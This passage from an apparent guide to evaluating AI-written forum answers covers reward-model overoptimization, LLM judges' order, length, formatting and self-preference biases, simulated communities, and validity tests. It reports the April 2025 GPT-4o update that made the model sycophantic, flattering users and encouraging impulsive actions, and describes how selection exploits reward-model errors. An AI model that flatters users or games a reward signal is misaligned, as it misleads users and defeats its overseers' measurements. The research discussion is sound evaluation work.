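Here α describes how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the improvement. Both depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration gives these gains:

| Drafts per answer | Divergence (nats) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
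| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

With these values, the gain peaks at about 1,400 drafts. Picking the best of 16 drafts would still be worthwhile, but going from 64 to 1,000 would add very little.

The reward model's score becomes misleading long before the true score starts to fall. Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount. The top-scoring of 16 drafts will then score about 2.5 standard deviations of true quality above an average draft. Only half of that lead is real, because picking the top score favours large positive errors as much as high quality. An evaluator who reports the winning draft's own score would therefore report twice the real improvement.

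More training data reduces the problem. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, so an evaluator with only a few hundred human comparisons shouldn't use them to train a reward model for selecting drafts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to the formula, and this version explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results of newer models.

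Some training methods learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in these methods. Correcting for length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied the problem in fiction, using Reddit votes from *LitBench*. They trained a large reference model on 21,000 pairs of stories, and it agreed with 79% of the votes on other pairs. They then trained smaller reward models on the reference model's choices. On a fixed set of stories, reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference model more often than those that gave only a verdict. But when the reward models were used to train story-writing models, the verdict-only reward models led to higher-rated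 stories in seven of eight comparisons. Even among versions of a single reasoning model, one with 79.2% accuracy was better for training than a later one with 82.3%.

The ratings in that comparison came from the reference model, which had also supplied the labels for the smaller reward models. In two of the comparisons, the verdict-only method led by 135 and 269 points, or win rates of about 69% and 82% on the usual scale. Raychev and colleagues then showed a different language model 40 pairs of stories from each comparison. It chose the verdict-only method's story in 17 pairs (43%) from the first and 25 pairs (63%) from the second. This sample is too small to show which method is better, but the leads were clearly smaller when the judge was a model that had played no part in the training.

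In one of the verdict-only runs, the highly rated stories were also repetitive, and 94% of them opened with the same line. Forum members would probably tire of that line after a few stories, but a reward model scores each answer separately, or compares two at a time, so it doesn't penalise a habit that appears in every answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case involved votes from real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

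OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but it didn't isolate the effect of the buttons. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

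The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

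The users' approval may have been sincere. People can like each flattering answer but dislike what the model becomes, so even an accurate measure of immediate approval can be a bad target. The same could happen on an advice forum, though perhaps less often, because most voters there are bystanders. Someone asking about a quarrel may enjoy hearing that they were right, while other members may downvote the answer for saying so.

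OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. An evaluator can do a small version of this by reading 50 of the highest-scoring answers in one sitting, which would reveal flattery or a repeated opening line.

### Choosing a separate judge

A reward model that trained a model or chose its answers should never also be used to evaluate it, because the reward model's own errors would appear as improvements in the score. The Zurich researchers followed this rule on r/ChangeMyView, where an LLM judge chose the drafts but the posters awarded the deltas.

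A reward model isn't independent either if it shares training labels or a base model with the one used to train the model being evaluated, as the story-writing models suggest. The evaluator should look for one with different training data and a different base model. This is easy to check for many open models but hard for commercial ones, because their developers seldom say which reward models they used. Commercial models have probably all been trained towards broadly similar preferences, so even a general reward model from another company is likely to overrate their answers relative to human ones.

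The reward model may also have been trained on data from the forum. Frick and colleagues list SHP, which contains Reddit votes, among the large preference datasets available to developers. If the reward model's training data included the threads that supply the human answers, the model may have memorised which comments voters preferred, so the evaluator should use threads newer than that data.

The effect of length and style on a reward model's scores needs a separate check. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model's scores respond to small changes in content but not to changes in style. An evaluator can run a simpler version by collecting pairs of comments in which the forum's members preferred the shorter one, and checking whether the reward model also scores it higher. If it scores the longer comment higher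 in most pairs, its scores will be of little use for evaluating a model that writes long answers.

Selecting drafts is fine if the evaluator intends to use the model that way. The reward model can then choose the best of 16 drafts for each of the 500 questions, and people can compare the chosen drafts with human answers for about $500. The evaluator should not use those comparisons to choose the reward model or the number of drafts, because that would again select for lucky errors, this time in the human ratings.

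## Language models as judges and as simulated community members

A reward model applies the preferences in its training data. An LLM judge is more flexible because the evaluator can tell it in plain words what to look for.

Evaluators can ask a general language model which of two answers is better, or how members of a named community would respond to them. The results may differ, because a careful list of options may be better advice than a joke that gets twice as many votes. Asking about the community is closer to the evaluator's purpose, but it works only if the model has learned what that community likes.

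### Running a judge

The procedure for comparing the model's answers with human ones is short:

1. Write a prompt containing the question, the two answers, the standard for judging them, and a request for a verdict of A, B or tie.
2. Present every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.
3. Repeat a sample of the calls to see how often the verdict changes by chance.
4. Use two or three judge models from different developers, none of them related to the model under test.
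5. Count a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Average the two orders for each question, then average over all the questions.

Suppose a judge gives these verdicts on the 500 questions, with no ties:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Questions | Value for each |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer wins both times | 240 | 1 |
| The human answer wins both times | 140 | 0 |
| The verdict changes with the order | 120 | 0.5 |

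The win rate is (240 + 60) / 500, or 60%. If the judge picked the first answer in all 120 unstable cases, always showing the model's answer first would have given a win rate of 72%, and always showing it second would have given 48%.

The wording of the prompt also matters. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of machine-written answers, in seven languages and on five criteria. Across three versions of the prompt, the same judge came first every time in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. An evaluator should try several wordings on spare questions and fix one before judging the 500.

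Asking a judge to compare two answers again in the same order is less useful than asking it with the order swapped. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, in *Reliability without Validity*. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, yet they had the two strongest order biases in the study. Repetition reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference for the first answer.

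Language models cost much less than human raters. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) puts the cost of comparing two answers in both orders at about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, one such comparison for each of 500 questions would cost between $0.50 and $7.50 in total, compared with about $500 for human raters.

### Order

Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured order bias as how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The bias was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4's result means an evaluator can't assume this of every such model.

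The preferred position also varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite tendency in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs of text summaries, and it chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of them and the first in both orders for one. Norman and colleagues found a bias of just 4.1 points for the same model on ordinary chat questions, so the evaluator should measure order bias on the forum's own questions.

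The share of pairs on which the verdict changes is a useful warning sign. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, point out that random error alone can't push it above 50%. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, independently of the order, the two verdicts conflict with probability

2 × p × (1 − p)

which is at most 0.5. Their Gemma 2 judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs. A judge that ignored the content and chose the first answer 88% of the time would do the same.

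When a judge's verdict changes after the two answers are swapped, counting the pair as half a win cancels the order bias but also discards any real preference the judge had. An unstable judge therefore moves the measured win rate towards 50%, and the evaluator should replace a judge whose verdict changes on half of the pairs.

### Length and formatting

People often choose the longer answer too, so a judge is biased toward length only if it does so more often than they do. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer almost equally often when the two lengths were within 25% of each other, but judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people when it was at least twice as long. That 9.1-point gap is the relevant one for an evaluator whose model writes 200 words where forum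 members write 50.

Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias, with a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for every judge. This is surprising because, if people tend to prefer longer answers, even a judge that agreed with them perfectly should show some correlation. The result is therefore weak evidence that length no longer matters.

Soumik separated length from content by padding answers to about 2.8 times their original length without improving them. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded version 44 percentage points more often than the original, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the original 12 points more often.

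Formatting had a larger effect than length for most of the judges. When they compared a version with headings and lists to a plain-prose version of the same content, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the formatted version by 76 points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68, and GPT-4o by only 10. On a sample of 30 such pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Most forum comments are plain prose, so this bias could easily lead a judge to prefer the model's answer when members would not.

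The evaluator can check how much formatting affects the model's judgments by having it judge the answers again with the formatting removed. If the win rate falls from 65% to 55%, formatting accounts for most of the lead over 50%. Members would see the formatting on the forum, so the win rate without it isn't necessarily more accurate, and human judgments are needed to determine how much members like it. To check the effect of length, the evaluator can compare the win rate on pairs of similar length with the win rate on the other pairs, though longer answers may also be better.

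Prompting can somewhat improve a model's agreement with human verdicts. Soumik combined both answer orders with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning, which raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance.

Reasoning by itself is less dependable, as it was for reward models. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked for an explanation before each verdict, six of the nine stronger judges got worse. The explanations are also poor evidence that a verdict is right, because they were quite coherent even when the verdict was wrong. Readers who saw only the explanation for a wrong verdict could tell which answer the judge had chosen 87% of the time.

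### A model's own output and its relatives'

A judge may also favour text written by itself or by a model from the same family. This bias is easy to confuse with a real difference in quality, because the answers it favours may actually be better.

Awuni and colleagues avoided the confusion by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Their Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, compared with 54.4% from judges in the other three families. Their Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the others. The advantage was 7.6 points in both cases, although the Qwen judge's share alone looks like strong favouritism and the Yi judge's looks neutral. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

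*PRIMEAPE* found that models related to the judge had an advantage of 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of twelve judge-model pairings. The advantage was largest for overall quality and naturalness, the criteria closest to taste. But the bias can also be negative. Of 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine disfavoured it, and three were close to neutral.

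One possible cause is that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%, though they don't claim that predictability caused the effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some self-preference remained among the most predictable answers, clearly for programming tasks but barely for health questions.

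The evaluator can check for this bias by comparing judges. If a judge related to the tested model gives a win rate of 67% and two unrelated judges give 60%, the extra seven points probably come from the relationship. Leaving out the related judge is the simplest remedy.

These measurements compare models with one another, so they don't show how much judges favour machine-written text over human text. If judges favour text partly because it is predictable, every judge may have some bias against human answers, and choosing an unrelated judge wouldn't remove it. The rewriting test for vote predictors, in which a model restates the human answers in its own style, also works for judges.

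### Agreement with people

In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. This is the best-known figure for LLM judges, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Norman and colleagues tested far newer models on the same benchmark and found 79% to 85% agreement, excluding pairs that people had called ties. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.38 to 0.51. If the verdicts were evenly split, the correction alone would cause a smaller drop, so ties presumably explain part of the difference.

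Adding more model judges has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with one another (0.46 after correcting for chance) more than with people (0.28). In 12.8% of comparisons of overall quality, all five gave the same verdict and the human labeller gave a different one. Their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. However, only one person labelled each pair, so some of the apparent mistakes may reflect that person's taste.

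*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put a number on the overlap, using a test with known answers. The errors of its nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. The formula is the one that applies to several ratings of the same pair. A second and third judge are still useful for exposing a family bias, but a unanimous panel is not strong evidence about a forum.

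Brooks and two colleagues mapped the posts of the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism. One of the colleagues, Alejandro Botas, had language models grade the quality of about a quarter of all posts since 2024 on a scale of 1 to 10. The grades correlated with karma, the forum's vote score. The correlation was higher for stronger models and for prompts that included a careful rubric and context from earlier posts. It was similar for posts from before and after the models' training data ended, so the models probably hadn't just memorised the scores.

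Botas thinks the grades partly track real quality. A forum member objected that they may track tone or complex language, which could also attract karma. Both may be true, and the correlation with karma can't distinguish them. Botas also thinks the grades are probably a worse measure of quality than karma, and most useful where no votes exist. An evaluator who doesn't post the answers has no votes, but a judge asked about quality can still miss what a forum rewards, so an evaluator who wants to estimate votes should ask the judge to predict them.

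### Asking for a community's verdict

To simulate a community, the evaluator changes the prompt and the form of the answer:

1. Describe the community, using its name, its own description and rules, and several past threads with their scores if the evaluator may use them.
2. Show the question and the two answers, and ask how many of 100 voting members would prefer each one.
3. Repeat with the answers swapped, with a few wordings of the prompt, and with models from different developers.
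4. Average the percentages over these runs and then over the questions. This gives the win rate directly.
5. Run everything again without the community's name and description, and once more with those of a different community.

If the result hardly changes in step 5, it probably reflects how the model rates answers in general. A large change shows that the description affected the result, but the effect may still be wrong.

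Asking a model what percentage of members would give each answer works better than asking it to play one member at a time. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tried both methods on survey questions with four models. On an American social survey, the distance between simulated and real answers (0 is a perfect match) was 0.056 to 0.090 when the models gave single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 when they gave percentages.

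Inventing members with different backgrounds could also make mild differences within a forum look like sharp divisions. In the same survey, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real respondents' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers.

### CommunityBench

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on the preferences of particular subreddits. The benchmark has 12,149 questions from 6,919 communities, with data from December 2020 to September 2025. For each question, the model received about four real comments, which differed in popularity and sentiment, and a profile of the community that GPT-4o had written from popular posts and comments. The model had to pick the comment that the community preferred, or estimate each comment's share of the support. In a separate task, it had to identify the community from the comments and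 their shares.

| Model | Picks the preferred comment | Rank correlation with the real shares | Recognises the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 0.15 | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.14 | 84.3% |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 0.17 | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 0.04 | 47.4% |

Guessing among four comments would be right 25% of the time, so even the best model was only modestly informative. The models recognised communities much more easily, but mostly from the subject. GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy at this task when Lin and Wei hid the vote shares. Recognising that a question comes from a gardening forum doesn't require knowing which reply gardeners would upvote.

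All the models that Lin and Wei tested this way did better with a written profile of the subreddit than with basic facts about it, and better still with raw conversations. They did worse on small communities than on large ones. An evaluator interested in a small forum should therefore supply real threads rather than rely on the model's training.

The low scores are partly due to how the votes were estimated. Reddit publishes a comment's score but not its separate upvotes and downvotes, so Lin and Wei inferred these from the score and the post's upvote ratio. Since every comment in a thread shares that ratio, each comment's estimated share of the votes is roughly proportional to its score. In a thread with four comments scoring 90, 60, 30 and 20 points, the shares would be about 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. The method doesn't correct for posting time, so it treats a comment that many people saw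 early as one that the community prefers.

DeepSeek-R1's results show why one measure isn't enough. Its estimated shares were the closest to the real ones on average, but their rank correlation with the real shares was 0.01. For example, an estimate of 25% for each of four comments is seldom far off, but it doesn't help to choose between them.

### CARE

In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) asked models to write a community's reaction instead of choosing one. Their benchmark, CARE, covers 207 subreddits and 9,947 real comments on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 from 2020. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one comment per post under three conditions. The prompt contained only the article in the first condition, added the subreddit's name in the second, and in the third also added the subreddit's description and an instruction to reason about its values before writing.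 GPT-5 then labelled the tone and attitude of the real and simulated comments.

| Condition | Attitude matches the community's | Tone matches a real comment | Sarcastic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 63% and 59% | 36% and 31% | 37% and 35% |
| Subreddit named | 62% and 63% | 35% and 34% | 30% and 28% |
| Description and reasoning added | 60% and 62% | 31% and 31% | 22% and 23% |

*The first figure in each pair is for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the second for Gemini 3.1 Pro.*

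Of the real comments, 22% were sarcastic, so the third condition matched the overall rate of sarcasm almost exactly. Community information also brought the average attitude of the simulated communities closer to that of the real ones. But the models were no better at predicting the tone of the reaction to a particular article, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse at this.

These results are compatible because an average doesn't depend on which comments are sarcastic. If a model is sarcastic at random in 22% of cases, its average matches the community's, but it and the community are both sarcastic in only about 5% of cases. A simulation could similarly predict that a forum dislikes about half of all long answers without predicting which ones. This would mislead an evaluator because a good model and a bad one would get much the same win rate.

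An attitude score of 63% is fairly close to what one comment can achieve, because the most upvoted real comment matched its community's overall attitude only 68% of the time. A randomly chosen tone matched it 40% of the time. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 63% without any information about the community.

The benefits also varied by subreddit. Naming the subreddit improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's match on tone in 95 subreddits and worsened it in 75. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it improved the match in 79 and worsened it in 85. Good results in one forum are therefore weak evidence about another. CARE covers a single year and subject, and it tests what models write rather than how they would vote, so it is only indirect evidence about win rates.

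### Whether simulated people differ enough

A simulation can get a community's average opinion right but understate how much its members disagree. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared simulated and real answers in four public datasets. For the typical question, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 63%, 58%, 49% and 99% of the human standard deviation, so the spread was much too narrow in three of the four datasets.

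A simulation exaggerates majorities when its simulated members' preferences vary less than real members' preferences do. Suppose real members' preferences between two answers follow a bell curve, and 60% prefer the model's answer. A simulation with the right average but 63% of the real spread would give about 66%, and one with 49% of the spread would give about 70%. If most members preferred the human answer, the simulation would underestimate the share who prefer the model's answer.

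Widening the spread of a model's answers doesn't make its predictions of individuals better. In one dataset, fine-tuning a model on people's earlier answers raised the spread from 63% to 93% of the spread among humans, but the model became worse at predicting how a particular person would differ from the average on a particular question. An evaluator who needs only the overall win rate can accept that loss, but one who wants to know whether newcomers and regulars would vote differently should ask people from both groups.

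## Checking a proxy against the community

A simulated forum, a reward model or a panel of paid raters will produce a score whether or not the community would agree with it, and evaluators often don't check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

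### Kinds of validity

A measurement is valid to the degree that it captures what it is claimed to capture. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take seven kinds of validity from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as ideology. Bean and colleagues use a similar list that includes ecological validity. Each kind corresponds to a different way a proxy can fail, and the proxies described so far include an example of each failure.

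| Kind | What the evaluator asks | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the method look reasonable? | A prompt asked whether a comment was in its community's top 5%, although half of the test comments were |
| Content | Does it cover what the forum rewards, and only that? | GPT-4 rated mental-health comments on seven aspects of quality, but humour wasn't one of them |
| Ecological | Do people judge under realistic conditions? | OpenAI's evaluators graded arguments against opinions they may not have held |
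| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | One model gave a story-writing method a win rate of about 69%, while another chose its stories in 43% of pairs |
| Discriminant | Does it ignore what it should ignore? | Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured headings and lists far more than people did |
| Hypothesis | Does it reproduce what we already know? | Most subreddits reward humour, but GPT-4o often treated witty comments as low effort |
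| Predictive | Does it predict anything outside the test? | Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce chatbots that did worse on Arena |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? | Training on thumbs-up clicks may have helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic |

Wallach and colleagues warn that comparing a measurement with labelled data tests only one narrow kind of validity. This is good advice for an abstract concept such as demeaning language, where the labels themselves are open to dispute. Votes are more concrete, so if a proxy reliably predicted real votes on a model's answers, an evaluator could accept most of the other failures in the table. Other kinds of validity matter mainly because that prediction is hard to test.

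They also point out that a measurement valid in one context may not be valid in another. An LLM judge that predicts votes well on a cooking forum needs a new check before anyone uses it on a relationship forum. It arguably also needs one when the model under test changes, since a new model may write in a style that the judge overrates.

### The votes nobody can collect

The proper test of a proxy is to post the model's answers unlabelled and count the votes, but an evaluator who could do that wouldn't need a proxy. There are three substitutes, but each is an incomplete test.

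| Evidence | Ordinary votes? | Model's answers? | Without an AI label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived votes on human comments | Yes | No | Yes |
| A consenting panel of members | No | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled posts made with permission | Yes | Yes | No |

The easiest check uses archived votes. The evaluator sets aside some old threads, has the proxy predict which of two comments members preferred, and compares its predictions with the scores, using only pairs in which the later comment scored much higher. If the predictions are often wrong, the proxy probably doesn't capture the community's preferences. Even if they are usually right, it may still be inaccurate on machine-written prose.

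A panel can test the proxy on the model's own answers, which the archive doesn't contain. But its members volunteered, know they are judging, and read each answer to the end, so their ratings may differ from the community's.

Posting labelled answers gives real votes from people scrolling as usual, but the sample will usually be small. If 27 of 50 labelled answers outscore a typical human comment, the rate is 54%, give or take about 14 points. A test of this size could rule out a proxy's prediction of 80% but not one of 65%. For the comparison to be valid, the proxy must also predict how often a *labelled* answer would finish with the higher score.

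The evaluator can learn more by connecting the three. The panel can judge 100 pairs of archived human comments along with the model's answers. If its members usually prefer the comment that got far more votes, their choices predict votes on human text fairly well. Half of the panel can also see the model's answers with the label used on the forum, and the evaluator can compare that half's choices with the live votes. If the panel's choices match the votes in both comparisons, its verdict on unlabelled answers is probably close to what the forum's would be. Confirming this would require posting unlabelled answers, which would break the rules.

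### Single answers and whole models

Once human judgments are available, we can check whether a proxy matches them on individual answers and on which models are better overall. A proxy can do well on one and poorly on the other, as some of the reward models tested on Arena votes did, because averaging removes some errors but not others.

Random errors by a judge don't necessarily change how models rank. If two models have true win rates of 60% and 55% against human answers, a judge that picks the right winner on a random 70% of questions will give them win rates of about 54% and 52%. The better model still ranks higher, given enough questions.

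Suppose a model's answers are exactly as good as the human answers but wordier, and the judge's bias toward length adds 8 points to the model's win rate. The measured win rate is then 58% instead of 50%, with a margin of error of 4.3 points on 500 comparisons and 1.4 points on 5,000. The extra comparisons shrink the margin of error without reducing the bias, so they only make the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer.

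Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. They had five LLM judges compare the answers in 4,000 Arena conversations, each of which had a visitor's vote. They then ranked the nine models by the votes and, separately, by each judge's verdicts, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders.

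| Judge | Agreement with single votes (kappa) | Agreement on the ranking (tau) | Right about which model was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

*The last column covers the 23 pairs of models with a clear winner among voters, and counts only those on which the judge's verdicts also gave a clear winner.*

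Flash-Lite and Haiku look poor on single answers, but they reversed the order of only two of the 36 pairs of models. Their kappas are low partly because Han and Kim left out conversations in which the visitor declared a tie but still let the judges call one, so every tie counted as a disagreement.

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the voters' preference reliably on 22 of 23 pairs of models, whereas the votes themselves sometimes needed more. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to do so on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may not reflect the model at its best. But Opus and Sonnet also agreed with the voters less than Haiku did, although they are much more capable. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. An evaluator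 shouldn't assume that the strongest model is the best judge of a community's taste.

Checking one judge against another is a weak substitute for human judgments. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies, but each was right about 22 of 23 pairs and both were wrong about the same one, so requiring them to agree removed no mistakes. Pairing either of them with Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Without human votes, an evaluator couldn't tell whether requiring agreement had removed mistakes.

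This is also why stable rankings are only mildly reassuring when they all come from language models. In *ProactBench* (2026), three judges agreed only moderately on single labels (kappas of roughly 0.35 to 0.46) but much better on the order of the models (rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.89). In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, changing the judge raised or lowered the scores but preserved the order of the systems. A bias shared by all the judges would also produce stable rankings.

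Such a bias can reverse which systems rank higher. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared search systems built on language models with reference systems whose quality the researchers controlled. Human judgments placed a selected group of the reference systems above all the LLM-based ones, but LLM judges placed every LLM-based system above that group.

A judge that ranks ten models perfectly may still favour all ten over human answers. The win rate against human answers therefore needs a separate check, in which people compare model and human answers side by side.

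### The ceiling on agreement

A proxy that agreed perfectly with the community would still disagree with some human ratings, because people are inconsistent and differ from one another. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that a human rater wouldn't match the majority every time, so a judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing the highest score possible.

For ratings on a scale, there is a standard correction. The reliability of a panel's average rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between answers, as opposed to the luck of who happened to rate them. Then

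observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A panel's true mean is the average that a very large number of similar raters would give. If the panel's averages have a reliability of 0.64, even a judge that matched the true mean perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.80 with them, the square root of 0.64. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with the panel's averages, their correlation with the true mean is about 0.50 / 0.80, or 0.63.

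To find the reliability, the evaluator can start from the intraclass correlation ρ between single ratings of the same answer. With m ratings for each answer,

reliability = m × ρ / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

so four ratings with a correlation of 0.31 have a reliability of 0.64. The same judge looks better or worse depending on how many people rated each answer:

| Ratings per answer | Reliability | Highest possible correlation | This judge's observed correlation |
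|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

An evaluator who compared a judge tested on single ratings with another tested on averages of ten could easily pick the worse one.

Differences in individual taste can lower a proxy's agreement with single votes. Han and Kim describe an analysis by Arena in which twelve judges compared answers from 1,460 conversations. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the visitor agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of that gap may come from visitors' individual tastes rather than a bias the judges share, so the evaluator should collect several ratings for at least some of the questions.

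The ceiling probably also explains part of the difference between benchmarks. Norman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.90 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on RewardBench, where one answer is meant to be clearly better, and 0.51 on MT-Bench, where people chose between two chat answers.

The correction removes only the noise from having too few raters. If the raters are crowdworkers, the corrected correlation estimates how well the judge tracks the opinion of crowdworkers in general, who may still disagree with the forum. The correction is also sensitive to the reliability estimate, and an estimate that is too low can produce a corrected correlation above 1. It is best to report the observed figure next to the corrected one.

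### Can the judge replace a rater?

Neither a correlation nor a kappa comes with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one. Their idea is that an LLM may stand in for human raters if it agrees with the other raters about as well as one of them would. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 questions:

1. Set one rater aside.
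2. For each question, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict as the LLM, and the share who gave the same verdict as the absent rater.
3. Count how often the LLM's share is at least as high as the rater's (call this proportion L), and how often the rater's is at least as high as the LLM's (H). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether L > H − ε, where ε is an allowance for the LLM's lower cost.
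5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 when the raters are crowdworkers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts. This choice can decide the result. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the LLM does at least as well as a rater on 78, and the rater does at least as well as the LLM on 80. The LLM wins with ε at 0.2 (p = 0.003) but not with ε at 0.1 (p = 0.11). Forum members are neither crowdworkers nor experts in the usual sense, so 0.1 is the cautious choice.

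In their experiments, on nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on MT-Bench, which is the dataset most like the task here because its raters also chose between two chatbots' responses. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones might do better. A good judge can also fail the test if there isn't enough data. The judge in *BenGER* beat none of the five raters, but they had graded only 15 solutions.

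A panel in which every member rates different questions doesn't suit this procedure. Omar and colleagues designed their successor test for that case, and it needs only three ratings per question, from anyone. It repeatedly resamples the questions, draws three human ratings for each, replaces one of them with the LLM's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The LLM passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples,

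alpha with the LLM > alpha without it − 0.1 × (1 − alpha without it)

If the human raters have an alpha of 0.38, the LLM may lower it to about 0.32. About 100 questions are often enough. At three ratings per question, 25 members could supply all 300 ratings by rating 12 pairs each.

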